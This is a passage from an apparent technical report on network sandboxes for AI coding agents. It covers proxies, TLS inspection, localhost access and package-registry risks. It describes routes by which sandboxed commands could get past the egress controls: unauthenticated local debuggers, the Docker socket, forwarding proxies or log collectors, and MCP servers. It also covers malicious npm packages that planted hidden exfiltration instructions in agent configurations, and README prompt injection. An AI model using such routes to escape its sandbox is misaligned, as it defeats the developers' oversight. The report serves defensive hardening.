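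Prasakis explains that a microVM's boundary is harder to attack than that of a sandbox that shares the host's kernel, because an attacker inside the microVM deals with that machine's own kernel and has to break out of the software running the virtual machine to reach the host. However, a careless allowlist is just as permissive in a virtual machine. Prasakis does not settle how Seatbelt compares, since the answer depends on which attacks the developer wants to stop.

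Programs that support proxies contact Docker's proxy directly. If a program ignores proxy settings, the sandbox redirects its TCP connections to a transparent proxy, which intercepts them without the program's involvement. According to its March 2026 documentation, Docker still blocked all raw TCP connections, so a database driver would have failed under any rule. By November, the same driver could connect if a rule permitted its destination.

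Vercel also redirects traffic. According to its *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, a firewall on the host intercepts TCP connections and name lookups, so programs need no proxy configuration.

GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* (April 2026) redirects a container's web traffic to a proxy called Squid. A container is an isolated environment that shares the host's kernel, and additional rules on the host filter all traffic on the container's network. In GitHub's example, a request to a forbidden site times out after ten seconds. The agent learns less from a timeout than from a 403 error, although the firewall's logs record the refusal.

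A transparent proxy has to find the hostname in the traffic itself, because an intercepted connection arrives with only an address and a port, whereas a CONNECT request states the hostname. Web requests and the start of most TLS connections contain the name. Many other protocols don't, so SSH and other non-web traffic need rules with an address and port, according to an undated article on Docker's website.

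| Design | What blocks direct connections | How programs reach the proxy | Database driver, permitted host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on Linux, October 2026 | A namespace with no outside network | Proxy variables | Fails |
| Winninger's prototype, 2026 | Firewall rules for the agent's account | Proxy settings | Fails, because the proxy accepts only port 443 |
| Docker, November 2026 | A virtual machine whose TCP traffic all goes to the host's proxy | Proxy settings or automatic redirection | Can connect |
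| GitHub's firewall, April 2026 | Firewall rules on the host | Automatic redirection of web traffic | No documented route |

### What a proxy can read

A proxy that doesn't terminate TLS can see an encrypted connection's hostname, port and destination address, and the timing and volume of its traffic. It can't read the path, the HTTP method, any passwords or tokens in the request, or the content.

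With TLS termination, the proxy decrypts the connection. It presents the client with a certificate for the requested site, signed by the proxy's own certificate authority, and the client accepts it because the sandbox trusts that authority. The proxy then checks the request against its rules. If the rules permit the request, the proxy encrypts it again and sends it to the real site over a separate connection. This allows the path and method rules from the previous section to work on encrypted traffic.

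Docker's proxy works this way, according to the article on Docker's website. A workshop by Collabnix, a community site, demonstrates this by requesting a site that the policy forbids. Inside the sandbox, the client completes a TLS handshake with the proxy before it receives a 403. The same request from the host reaches the site and shows the site's normal certificate. Claude Code's default proxy needs only the hostname, so it can refuse earlier, when it receives the CONNECT request.

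Checking the hostname the client states is weaker than inspecting the traffic, because the proxy doesn't verify that the encrypted traffic is going to that host. For users who need stronger checks, Anthropic recommends a custom proxy that terminates TLS and inspects traffic. In October 2026, Claude Code also had an experimental setting, `tlsTerminate`, that made the built-in proxy terminate TLS. It was meant to let the proxy insert credentials without exposing them to sandboxed commands, and it didn't filter content.

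When the proxy terminates TLS, every tool in the sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificate authority. A tool that keeps its own list of authorities, or accepts only one particular certificate, will reject the connection. The proxy also handles passwords, tokens and source code unencrypted, so a fault in it or its logs could expose all of them. It must also check each real site's certificate, because the client receives only the proxy's.

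Winninger leaves most traffic encrypted so the proxy can't read it, and accepts that the policy then can't distinguish paths or methods. The exception is traffic between the agent and its model, which a second proxy reads to flag prompt injection. For a developer who needs only package registries, a hostname check may be enough. A company that wants the agent to reach some repositories on a code host but not others needs to decrypt the traffic at the proxy (TLS termination) or set restrictions at the code host.

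### What runs outside the boundary

All these mechanisms limit only the processes inside them. Each product draws that line in a different place.

| Product and date | Inside the network boundary | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the developer's machine, October 2026 | Shell commands and the processes they start | Built-in web and file tools, local MCP servers, hooks, helper programs, commands the user excludes |
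| Claude Code in the cloud, July 2026 | The session's own network traffic | Connectors that run through Anthropic's servers, the separate GitHub proxy |
| Codex on the developer's machine, May 2026 | Commands and the processes they start | Web search, MCP servers, connectors |
| Codex in the cloud, May 2026 | Commands in the agent phase | Setup scripts, which have network access |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent, July 2026 | Processes started through the Bash tool | MCP servers, setup steps |
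| Docker sandboxes, November 2026 | Everything in the virtual machine | Local and remote MCP servers, setup commands the user approves for the host |

Hooks are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, for example after each edit.

The claim "the agent is sandboxed" therefore needs checking against the tools the agent uses. Suppose the shop's developer turns on Claude Code's sandbox and allows only the npm registry. The sandbox covers shell commands, including the tests and `npm install`. If the agent opens the rounding library's documentation with WebFetch, Claude Code's built-in tool for reading web pages, separate permission rules apply instead of the sandbox's allowlist. A local MCP server for the team's issue tracker and a hook that reformats the code both run outside the sandbox, with the developer's full access.

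The permission rules for WebFetch also affect the sandbox. If the developer permanently allows WebFetch to read a documentation site, Claude Code adds that site to the sandbox's allowlist. Any sandboxed command that uses the proxy can then connect to it, though the developer may have meant only to let the agent read a page. If the developer answers a command's network prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the approval as a WebFetch rule, which applies to both WebFetch and sandboxed commands. A domain added to the sandbox's own `allowedDomains` list applies only to commands.

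The agent decides when to call an MCP server, so a server that can fetch any web address gives the agent a route to the web that the command sandbox doesn't control. Docker's *Security model* (October 2026) advises treating local MCP servers as trusted parts of the host. A local server that starts a container uses the host's copy of Docker, not the isolated one inside the virtual machine. Organisations can restrict MCP tools with separate policies, but Docker's network rules for the virtual machine don't cover the server's own connections.

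Unix sockets are another possible gap on Linux, because a separate network namespace doesn't by itself block every local channel between programs. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that sandboxed commands on WSL2 couldn't start Windows programs, because the sandbox blocked the socket involved. By October its documentation said that the block works only with an optional filter, so a user who relies on it should check that the filter is installed. Anthropic also warns that allowing access to Docker's socket effectively gives a command access to the host.

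Agents sometimes run without a sandbox. In Prasakis's survey, only 26 of the 68 agent users (38.2%) were using one, even though a third of the respondents worked in security. Even when a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, commands run without it if a required component is missing, unless the `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code exit instead. Anthropic recommends asking Claude to run a few test commands to confirm that the sandbox works. Commands the developer types at Claude Code's own shell prompt usually don't test the sandbox because they run outside it.

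Running the entire agent inside the boundary closes most of these gaps. Anthropic suggests using a container, a virtual machine or its own sandbox runtime. WebFetch, hooks and MCP servers that start inside the container or virtual machine then have the same network limits as shell commands. GitHub's firewall for agentic workflows can also enclose the entire agent, and one of its examples encloses both Copilot's command-line version and an MCP server that Copilot starts.

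The sandbox's network rules still don't cover tools that run on the provider's servers. By default, Codex's web search takes results from an index that OpenAI maintains, so the agent can read web content even when its commands have no network access. The only connection visible from the sandbox is the usual one to OpenAI. A domain rule can't block the search without also blocking the connection the model needs, so a developer who wants to prevent web search has to turn it off in Codex's settings.

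## Localhost: why testing a local server differs from calling the web

In the shop repair, the agent starts the development server on localhost, port 3000, and requests the checkout page from it. This often fails, even though none of the data has to leave the computer and a developer could reasonably expect the request to work under any egress policy. In some sandboxes the server can't start, while in others it starts but the next command can't connect to it. Some of the settings that fix this allow much more additional access than others.

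### Several places with the same name

Localhost refers to the loopback interface of the network environment in which a program runs, and one computer can hold several such environments, each with its own ports. A program that runs normally on the developer's machine, the host, can reach other programs on the host at localhost. A command in its own network namespace can reach only programs listening inside that namespace, and at first there are none. Each container usually has its own namespace, so a web application in one container won't find a database in another at localhost. A virtual machine also has its own loopback interface.

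Two servers on the same computer can therefore both listen on localhost, port 3000, without a conflict, and a client reaches the one that shares its loopback. Separate loopbacks can also break logins. Many command-line tools complete a login by sending the browser back to an address on localhost, where they wait for the result. If the tool runs inside a sandbox and the browser runs on the host, the browser contacts the host's localhost, where nothing is listening, and the login fails.

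On macOS, Seatbelt restricts a command's connections, but the command still shares localhost with everything else on the Mac. A command allowed to use localhost can therefore also reach the developer's other programs that listen there.

### Three local connections

The same sandbox can treat three kinds of local connection differently. In the first, `npm test` starts the shop's development server and then requests the checkout page. In the second, the agent starts the server with one command, leaves it running, and requests the page with a later command. In the third, the tests query a PostgreSQL database on port 5432 that the developer started on the host before the session.

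| Sandbox | Server started by the same command | Server started by an earlier command | Database on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on Linux, October 2026 | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Claude Code on macOS, October 2026 | Needs `allowLocalBinding` | Needs `allowLocalBinding` | Needs `allowLocalBinding` |
| Codex on Linux with its policy proxy, 2026 | Should work | Should fail | Fails for most database drivers |
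| Codex on macOS with its policy proxy, 2026 | Needs `allow_local_binding` | Needs `allow_local_binding` | Needs `allow_local_binding` |
| Docker sandbox, September 2026 | Works | Works | Needs `host.docker.internal` and a rule for the port |

According to Anthropic, Claude Code on Linux gives every sandboxed command its own localhost in a separate namespace, so a command can't reach a server that an earlier command left running. The simplest fix is to start the server and run the tests in the same command, which requires no extra network access. The `allowLocalBinding` setting has no effect on Linux. If the tests need a database, the test script can also start a temporary one, so it doesn't have to run outside the sandbox to reach a database on the host.

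On macOS, `allowLocalBinding` lets sandboxed commands listen on ports and connect to any port on localhost. It is off by default, so a development server normally can't start inside the sandbox.

Adding localhost to Claude Code's allowed domains doesn't affect direct connections, so a test that connects directly still fails. Claude Code sets `NO_PROXY`, a variable that lists destinations programs should contact without the proxy, so most tools connect to localhost directly and the proxy never checks the entry. The entry also widens the policy, because a command that does use the proxy can then reach every port on the host's localhost.

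Codex commands had no network access by default in May 2026, and this apparently rules out loopback too. The Codex developer viyatb-oai describes two network modes on Linux in *feat(linux-sandbox): implement proxy-only egress via TCP-UDS-TCP bridge*. The policy proxy mode permits internet sockets, which programs use for both loopback and remote connections, while the older restricted mode seemingly doesn't. With the proxy on, a test should therefore be able to start a server and connect to it. According to Codex's *linux sandbox* notes, the command still runs in a separate namespace and can reach only the configured proxy endpoints on the host. A database driver that ignores the proxy therefore can't reach port 5432 on the host.

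*Improve macOS Seatbelt network and unix socket handling* (viyatb-oai, 2026) reports a change that makes local helper servers on macOS less likely to fail when they start under the proxy. Turning on network access without the proxy also makes local tests work, but only because no egress policy is then in force.

In a Docker sandbox, all the agent's commands share one virtual machine, so a server started by one command stays reachable from later ones. The agent can install and start its own database there, as Docker's *Develop and test locally* explains. Anything it installs disappears when the developer removes the sandbox.

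To reach a database on the host, the agent has to use the hostname `host.docker.internal`, because 127.0.0.1 refers to the virtual machine. Docker's proxy translates the name to localhost before it forwards the request, so the developer has to allow `localhost:5432` even though the program connects to `host.docker.internal:5432`. Docker demonstrates this only with a web request, but a database driver should also work because Docker's rules can now permit other TCP traffic. Developers who use Docker's Open preset should check whether it already allows access to services on the host.

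### The argument for leaving loopback open

Leaving localhost open would make sandboxes easier to use, and there is a reasonable argument for it. An egress policy mainly controls what leaves the machine, and loopback traffic stays on it. Programs that listen on localhost mostly run under the developer's own account, so they should have no more authority than the agent. They also answer requests without passing data on elsewhere. If all this is true, blocking loopback breaks tests without protecting anything.

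The argument largely holds inside a command's private namespace, where every server is a child process of the command and inherits its limits. The host's loopback is different because the developer's other programs listen there, and some do things the sandbox forbids.

A debugger, for example, can pause another program, inspect its memory and often run code inside it, and some debuggers accept requests on a local port without a password. Their designers assumed that anyone who could connect from the same machine already had the developer's access. That is true of an agent without a sandbox, which can do directly anything the debugger could do for it. But a debugger on the host has more access than a sandboxed agent does. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command can use an unauthenticated service like this to act outside the sandbox. This can happen without any data leaving the machine, so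 limiting the agent to loopback traffic doesn't prevent it. The developer can run the debugger inside the sandbox, require authentication, or keep its port closed to the agent.

The socket that controls Docker on the host is a more serious case. Docker's command-line tool sends requests to a background service, usually through a Unix socket at `/var/run/docker.sock`. This service can start containers with access to the host's files. It can therefore do more than the program that calls it. According to Docker, putting the host's socket into an agent's container would give the agent "full access to your environment". Docker avoids this by running a separate copy of its engine inside each sandbox. The University of Cambridge's *docker sandboxes for agentic ai* accordingly lists the host's processes and its Docker service among the things an agent can't use.

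Claude Code's sandbox doesn't support Docker commands, so Anthropic suggests letting commands that match a narrow pattern, such as `docker compose *`, run outside it. If the same command line also runs something else, such as `npm ci`, the whole line stays in the sandbox unless another pattern covers that part. But Docker Compose takes its instructions from a project file that the agent can usually edit, so even a narrow pattern lets the agent influence which containers start and what they can access. Asking the developer to approve each run helps only if they also read that file.

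Some local services have extra authority by design. By default, Docker's sandboxes forward the host's SSH agent, a program that holds the developer's private keys. The keys stay on the host, but any process in the sandbox can use the SSH agent to authenticate or sign data with them. Forwarding is convenient for pushing code, and developers who don't need it can turn it off.

Egress proxies can run locally and forward data to other machines, so the claim that local services don't pass data on is the weakest part of the argument. In July 2026, Codex's proxy listened on 127.0.0.1, port 3128, by default, so a web request from a Codex sandbox could begin as a loopback connection. This is safe only because the proxy checks the destination. If another proxy on the same loopback interface forwards requests without those checks, the allowlist no longer limits what the agent can reach.

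Anthropic describes a version of this problem in Claude Code, which directs commands to two local proxies and lets users replace either one. If a user replaces only one, commands can still connect through the replacement, and the remaining built-in proxy's domain lists don't limit what they reach that way. The replacement therefore needs its own domain rules.

Log collectors can forward data too. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) includes an example configuration that sends Codex's activity logs to a collector on localhost, port 14318, and the company's managed settings also let Codex use localhost. Collectors commonly pass logs on to a central server. If this one does, and accepts messages from any local program, a sandboxed command could send data off the machine through it. OpenAI doesn't report that this has happened. A collector that requires authentication and sends data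 only to the company's own server would reduce the risk.

Loopback access is harmless when everything the agent can reach was started inside the same sandbox and has the same limits. The risk of access to the host's loopback depends on what is running there, which can change during a session. A developer might open every port in the morning, when only the test server is running, and start a debugger in the afternoon that the agent can then reach. Access to a single test database is easier to justify, as long as the database contains no valuable data and the agent's account has no rights beyond it.

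### Listening is a separate permission

A server listens on a port and accepts connections from other programs, such as a test client. Egress policies generally don't cover incoming connections, even though the server sends its replies out over them.

The address a server listens on determines who can reach it. A server on 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from programs that share its loopback interface, which is enough for a test on the same machine. A server on 0.0.0.0 listens on all the machine's IPv4 interfaces, including Wi-Fi, so other machines on the network can connect unless a firewall stops them. Anthropic warns that this can happen on macOS with `allowLocalBinding` turned on. If the shop's development server listened on 0.0.0.0 in a café, other customers might be able to open the unfinished site and anything else the server makes available.

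Docker gives the opposite advice for servers inside its sandboxes, which should listen on 0.0.0.0. To view the shop in the host's browser, the developer publishes the port. The mapping `8080:3000`, for example, connects port 8080 on the host to port 3000 in the virtual machine. These connections don't arrive on the virtual machine's loopback, so a server listening only there wouldn't receive them. Docker listens only on the host's loopback, so publishing the port this way doesn't expose the shop to the office network.

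A mismatch between IP versions commonly causes a failure that looks like a policy block. The host may resolve localhost to the IPv6 address ::1 instead of 127.0.0.1. Docker accepts the connection on either address, but if the server in the sandbox supports only IPv4, the browser can report "connection reset by peer". The developer can fix this by making the server listen on `[::]`, which accepts both IPv4 and IPv6, or by publishing the port for IPv4 only. Published ports remain after a restart, so the developer should remove the mapping after the test.

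### One port or a general switch

An exception for one host and port is much safer than a switch that allows all local access, because the risk comes from whatever else listens on the host. With the Docker rule `localhost:5432`, the agent can reach the test database but not a debugger on another port. But the rule identifies only a port number, so if the developer stops the database and another program takes the port, the agent can reach that program. By March 2026, Docker was advising users to include a port.

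| Setting | What it opens |
|---|---|
| Docker: `localhost:5432` | One port on the host |
| Claude Code: `127.0.0.1:8080` as an allowed domain | One port on the host, for programs that use the proxy |
| Codex: `localhost` as an allow rule | Any port on the host's localhost, through the proxy |
| Claude Code on macOS: `allowLocalBinding` | Listening on ports, and connections to every localhost port |
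| Codex: `allow_local_binding` | Local access, and private addresses as well |
| Claude Code: `allowAllUnixSockets` | Every Unix socket that file permissions allow |

Grida calls `allowLocalBinding` "ambient local-network authority", meaning that every sandboxed command gets the access whether or not it needs it. In version 0.0.65 of Anthropic's sandbox package, the setting allowed listening, incoming connections and outgoing loopback connections together on macOS. A developer who only wants the agent to start a server therefore also lets it connect to everything else on localhost. When a command needs only one connection, Grida recommends leaving the setting off and having a trusted program open that connection and pass it to the command. This requires custom code, so it suits companies that build their own agent tools better than a developer who wants to run some tests.

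A database such as PostgreSQL can accept connections through a Unix socket instead of a local port. In *Claude Code Sandbox*, the software firm makandra uses a socket to give the agent access to a PostgreSQL database that it apparently couldn't reach over localhost. The project's configuration leaves out the database's hostname inside the sandbox, so the driver uses the socket. The firm's updated note shows that it also turns on `allowAllUnixSockets`, which allows access to every other socket too, potentially including Docker's. On WSL2, the setting also lifts the block on starting Windows programs.

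On macOS, Claude Code's `allowUnixSockets` setting can allow individual sockets. Apache Magpie's *sandbox troubleshooting* explains that this doesn't work on Linux, where the only way to lift the block is to allow all sockets. A Linux developer who needs only a test database might be better off starting it inside the command. Codex's policy can list individual sockets by path, but OpenAI advises using this sparingly and gives Docker's socket as its example.

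Codex's narrowest exception for connections to an address is an exact rule for `localhost` or a local IP address. Wildcards don't count as local exceptions, so a `*` rule for the public internet doesn't allow access to the developer's machine. But Codex removes port numbers from its patterns, so a `localhost` rule meant for the test database also allows connections to a debugger on another port.

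Codex's `allow_local_binding` setting permits more than local binding. By default, Codex blocks loopback, link-local and private destinations, and OpenAI says the setting gives "wider local/private reach". When it is on, allowlisted hostnames that resolve to private addresses also become reachable. A developer who turned it on to run the shop's server could therefore also give the agent access to a staging system already on the allowlist. In July 2026, OpenAI advised using the setting only when a task needs such hostnames.

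On macOS, turning on `allow_local_binding` also lets commands send DNS queries directly to port 53 on remote machines, according to viyatb-oai's *fix: unblock private DNS in macOS sandbox*. The sandbox had blocked queries from DNS tools such as `dig` because they ignore proxy settings. The change doesn't open other outbound traffic, but a query contains the name being looked up and can leave the local machine, which developers may not expect from the setting's name. If DNS queries are a concern, they can leave the setting off or restrict port 53 with a firewall outside the sandbox.

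## Package registries: why they are allowed and what that permits

Most access levels that allow traffic beyond the code host include package registries, because agents need them to install a project's dependencies. GitHub says Copilot's recommended allowlist is for this purpose, and Anthropic warned in July 2026 that package installs in Claude Code's cloud fail at the None level. Without a registry, the shop repair would have stopped at the first test run.

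Registry access also looks safer than it is. The vendors' own lists and the attacks of 2026 show that traffic can go out as well as in, that the content is not always trustworthy, and that the permitted hosts serve more than packages.

### One install and its hosts

Suppose the shop's missing library is on the npm registry and has two unusual dependencies. One is a date parser that is hosted on GitHub and was never published on npm. The other is an image tool with an install script, which the package manager runs automatically during installation to download a prebuilt program.

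When the agent runs `npm install` to add a library, npm first fetches the library's metadata from registry.npmjs.org. The metadata lists the library's versions, its dependencies and the address of each archive, a compressed file containing the code. npm then downloads the archive from the same host. Python's pip needs two hosts, pypi.org for the metadata and files.pythonhosted.org for the archives. A rule that allows only pypi.org lets pip find a package but not download it.

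The install then contacts hosts outside the registry. npm fetches the date parser from GitHub, and the image tool's script downloads its program from wherever the author hosts it, often a GitHub release page.

| Step | Typical host | Policy that permits only the registry | npm 12, July 2026 default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | registry.npmjs.org | Allows it | Continues |
| Package archive | registry.npmjs.org | Allows it | Continues |
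| Dependency in a git repository | github.com | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| Program fetched by an install script | A GitHub download host or the author's server | Refuses it | Doesn't run the script |

The last column reflects a recent change. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that npm used to automatically run install scripts, compile native code during installation, and fetch git dependencies and archives from arbitrary web addresses. npm now does these things only with the user's permission.

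These defaults protect a developer who doesn't know that a dependency contains a script, but they are a weak boundary for an agent because it can usually edit the files that hold the settings. npm records approved scripts in the project's package.json, and according to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), that file or .npmrc can also permit git and web sources. An egress rule enforced outside the sandbox still blocks the connection after such an edit.

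A blocked script can be confusing because the install may still finish, and the tests fail later because a program is missing. The developer might then allow github.com, which permits far more than that one download. Even that might not help in Claude Code's cloud, where, as of July 2026, Anthropic's GitHub proxy returned a 403 when a setup script tried to download a release file from a repository the user hadn't attached to the session.

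### What else the presets allow

The "Common dependencies" preset in Codex cloud had 71 entries in May 2026, and OpenAI listed the same 71 in September. Fewer than half are language registries or sites closely tied to them. The entries are grouped below by each domain's main use, though a few would fit in two groups.

| Group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Language package registries and related sites | 28 | npmjs.org, pypi.org, crates.io, rubygems.org |
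| Websites of tools and software projects | 18 | nodejs.org, apache.org, k8s.io |
| Operating system packages | 9 | debian.org, ubuntu.com |
| Code hosts | 6 | github.com, githubusercontent.com, gitlab.com, bitbucket.org, launchpad.net, sourceforge.net |
| Container registries | 5 | docker.io, ghcr.io, quay.io |
| Broad corporate domains | 5 | google.com, azure.com, microsoft.com, oracle.com, visualstudio.com |

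The corporate domains are the hardest to justify. If a bare name covers its subdomains, as it probably does in Codex cloud, google.com includes Google's document and file storage services, where anyone can open an account, and azure.com includes names that Microsoft assigns to its cloud customers' machines. OpenAI doesn't explain why google.com is on the list. It may be there for Google's Android libraries, but maven.google.com and dl.google.com would be enough for those.

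Kiro listed the same 71 domains in October 2026 and added amazonaws.com and aws.amazon.com. Amazon's customers store files under amazonaws.com, so this entry has the same problem as the Azure storage wildcard in Docker's Balanced preset.

Claude Code's Trusted list of July 2026 is longer and mostly names exact hosts, which makes it easier to check. But it also contains `*.amazonaws.com`, `*.googleapis.com` and monitoring services such as Sentry and Datadog, which exist to receive data from other people's programs. A user who builds a Custom list can add the whole list by ticking a box for the "default list of common package managers", although that label describes only part of what the box permits.

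Copilot's recommended allowlist, as GitHub summarizes it, is closer to a dependency preset. In July 2026 the summary listed package and container registries, certificate authorities and the hosts that supply browsers for automated tests. The firewall separately permits the hosts that Copilot needs to work with GitHub.

A developer who wants to allow only package installs can start with an empty allowlist and add the hosts that the project's package manager uses. For the shop, that might be registry.npmjs.org alone. Installs will fail whenever a dependency comes from another host, but for many projects this will happen rarely enough to handle case by case.

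Even a host dedicated to packages serves text as well as code, because registries publish each package's README, a description written by its author. OpenAI gives a dependency's README as an example of untrusted content that can carry a prompt injection.

### Malicious releases of genuine packages

A registry rule identifies the server but not the author of a package, and even a trusted author's releases can turn malicious. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026). Because the attackers had taken over TanStack's own release process, the malicious versions carried valid provenance, accurate signed records of the repository and build process that produced them.

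The same month, a compromised maintainer account led to 639 malicious versions of 323 packages, many from the charting project AntV, as The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (2026) reports. Both attacks involved a worm, malware that spreads by using stolen credentials to publish infected versions of the victim's packages.

Reports differ on the size of ChainDrop, a related worm in August. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, counts over 400 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives more than three times as many on the same day. Two billion is the packages' normal number of monthly installs, so it doesn't measure how many machines received a malicious version.

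Registries scan new releases, but the scans miss things. In September 2026 the security company Aikido found a worm payload that researchers had already documented in four new npm releases, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*

Turning off install scripts removes one way for malicious code to run, but the code can still run after installation. On 17 November 2026, attackers published two malicious releases of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, on PyPI. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the harmful code ran whenever Python started, even if no program imported the toolkit. Turning off npm's install scripts couldn't have stopped it. In the shop repair, the tests also load the new library and run its code a few seconds after the install.

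Some malicious packages target coding agents. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes 19 npm packages, some of which imitated AI coding tools. The packages altered the configuration of assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor to give the assistants hidden instructions to read sensitive files and send them out. The attack relied on package code being able to change the agent's settings, so the obvious remedy is to make those settings read-only inside the sandbox. In May 2026, OpenAI documented that Codex's default mode on the developer's machine does this for a project's `.codex` directory.

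### Data that leaves through permitted hosts

An egress policy that allows the registry allows all these downloads, but it can still block the malicious code from sending out the data it collects. The agent-framework malware sent its data to a public web service that is on neither OpenAI's preset nor Anthropic's Trusted list, so a policy using either list would have blocked the connection.

Such a list might not stop the AntV malware's fallback. When its usual destinations failed, the malware uploaded the stolen data to new public GitHub repositories under the victim's own account. The Hacker News counted more than 2,500 of these repositories. The fallback broke the assumption that a host permitted for downloads would receive no data. Claude Code's cloud should do better here because its GitHub proxy limits pushes and API requests.

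npm's registry also works in both directions, since developers publish packages to the host from which others download them. A rule for registry.npmjs.org therefore permits publishing if the agent can read a publishing token. The surest remedy is to keep such tokens out of the sandbox.

GitHub, which runs npm, is also limiting what a stolen token can do. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announces that tokens exempt from two-factor authentication will no longer be able to publish directly from around January 2027. A person will then have to approve any release uploaded with such a token before it becomes public.

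### Package names that models invent

A model can also try to install a package whose name it made up. The install fails and does little harm, unless someone has already registered the name and published malware under it. Researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often models invent package names. In April 2026, Churilov gave each of five models about 40,000 programming questions, half for Python and half for JavaScript, reused from an earlier study so that the results would be comparable. He extracted the packages named in install commands and import statements from the 199,840 answers. In November, he checked the names against the live registries, using two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and excluded packages that already existed when the model gave its answer.

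| Model | Invented, share of package mentions | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% |

The 2024 study found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only model in the new group with openly available weights, now has about the same rate as the commercial models. The lowest rate has hardly improved since 2024, when it was 3.59%. All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

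Of 2,282 invented names, someone registered 25 within about six months. One of these is known to have carried malware, but Churilov didn't inspect the files in most of the others. Multiplying the rates suggests that roughly one package mention in 2,000 would lead to a name registered after the model invented it, if the registered names come up as often as the other invented ones. An attacker would prefer names that come up more often. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware, which the registries had removed.

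Churilov's list of the 104 shared names was accidentally public from April to November, which made it possible to test whether publishing names leads people to register them. About 1% of the names in each group, published and unpublished, were registered. The groups were too small to reliably detect a rise to less than about 10%, so the result gives only limited reassurance.

The study covered single answers, not agents that can look things up. An agent that tries to install a package that doesn't exist sees an error and can correct itself, so invented names probably cause fewer lasting mistakes in its work. But if an attacker has registered the name, the install succeeds and nothing prompts the agent to check.

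### Network access only during setup

By default, Codex cloud allows internet access only during setup. Secrets that the user configures, such as a token for a private registry, are also available during setup, and Codex removes them before the agent starts. Vaughan (2026) points out in *Codex Cloud Environments* that ordinary environment variables stay available to the agent for the whole task. If a developer stores the token as one of these variables, the agent can read it.

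This design works well against prompt injection in the agent phase, because a misled agent has no access to the setup secrets and its commands have no route out. It does not protect the secrets from the packages, whose install scripts run during setup, when the secrets are present and the whole internet is open. Most of the 2026 attacks targeted this kind of credential. The developer can reduce the risk by giving the setup phase a read-only package token and leaving install scripts disabled.

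In Claude Code's cloud, by contrast, setup scripts had the same access level as the rest of the session in July 2026. At the Trusted level, a malicious package therefore couldn't send data to an unlisted host even during setup, but the listed hosts remained reachable while the agent worked. The cloud had no separate store for secrets, and Anthropic advised against putting credentials in the environment's variables, which everyone who uses the environment can read.

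Both products save and reuse the result of the setup, which affects how long a malicious package survives. Anthropic rebuilds its saved copy after about seven days, or earlier if the user changes the setup script or the permitted hosts. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments* (April 2026), Business and Enterprise users who share a Codex environment also share its saved copy. One bad install could therefore reach a whole team even after the registry has removed the package. A team that learns of an attack should reset the saved copy as well as fix the dependency.

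The agent can also influence a later setup phase. If it adds a dependency to package.json and a colleague merges the change, the next setup may install that package with full network access. Reviewers should check dependency changes as carefully as code changes.

A sandbox may not cover packages that developers install on their own machines. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) describes a malicious release of the npm package for Tensorlake, a service that runs agents in isolated environments. Developers install this package on their own computers or build servers to use the service, so the malware ran there, outside Tensorlake's isolated environments.

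### Narrower rules for the same hosts

Codex cloud can limit the agent's requests to the HTTP methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally only read. This blocks the usual ways of publishing a package or uploading a file, but the agent can still download malicious packages. The limit can also break an install that depends on a git repository, because git fetches code over HTTPS with a POST request. NVIDIA's OpenShell has to permit that request explicitly in its rule for cloning.

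OpenShell's rules about which programs may connect to a host can also narrow registry access. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox lets me restrict an AI coding agent* (2026) gives an example in which only the package managers pip and uv may connect to PyPI's two hosts. NVIDIA states that other programs, including the agent, can't reach the registry.

OpenShell identifies a connection by the executable that makes it. Because pip is usually a script that the Python interpreter runs, a rule that lists only pip may block pip's own connections. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* (March 2026) therefore lists the interpreter as well, which gives every Python program in the sandbox the same access as pip. NVIDIA's npm example does the same for JavaScript programs by listing Node.js.

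The default policy also opens github.com and api.github.com to the same programs, partly because uv downloads prebuilt copies of Python from GitHub. Elsewhere, the policy lets git fetch from GitHub but not push. The Python rule can't apply a similar limit because it relays GitHub traffic without decrypting it. A developer who has already installed Python can remove the GitHub hosts from the rule if no dependency comes from GitHub.

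### Control over which releases arrive

An internal mirror is a company's own copy of a registry. Eric Paulsen of Coder, which sells a firewall for agents, recommended one after the agent-framework attack. Help Net Security quotes his advice to install only approved versions from the mirror, delete build environments after each job, use credentials that expire within an hour and block unlisted destinations. With a mirror, the egress policy needs to allow only one host for packages, and an invented package name fails because nobody has approved it.

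All this depends on the approval step, because a mirror that automatically copies whatever appears on npm will copy malicious releases too. The policy should also stop permitting the public registry. Churilov recalls a weakness disclosed in 2021, in which a package manager could silently replace a company's internal package with a public one of the same name. This happened because the package manager treated both sources as equally valid, and a sandbox that can reach only the mirror leaves it only one source. Someone also has to maintain the mirror and approve new packages quickly enough, or developers will ask for exceptions.

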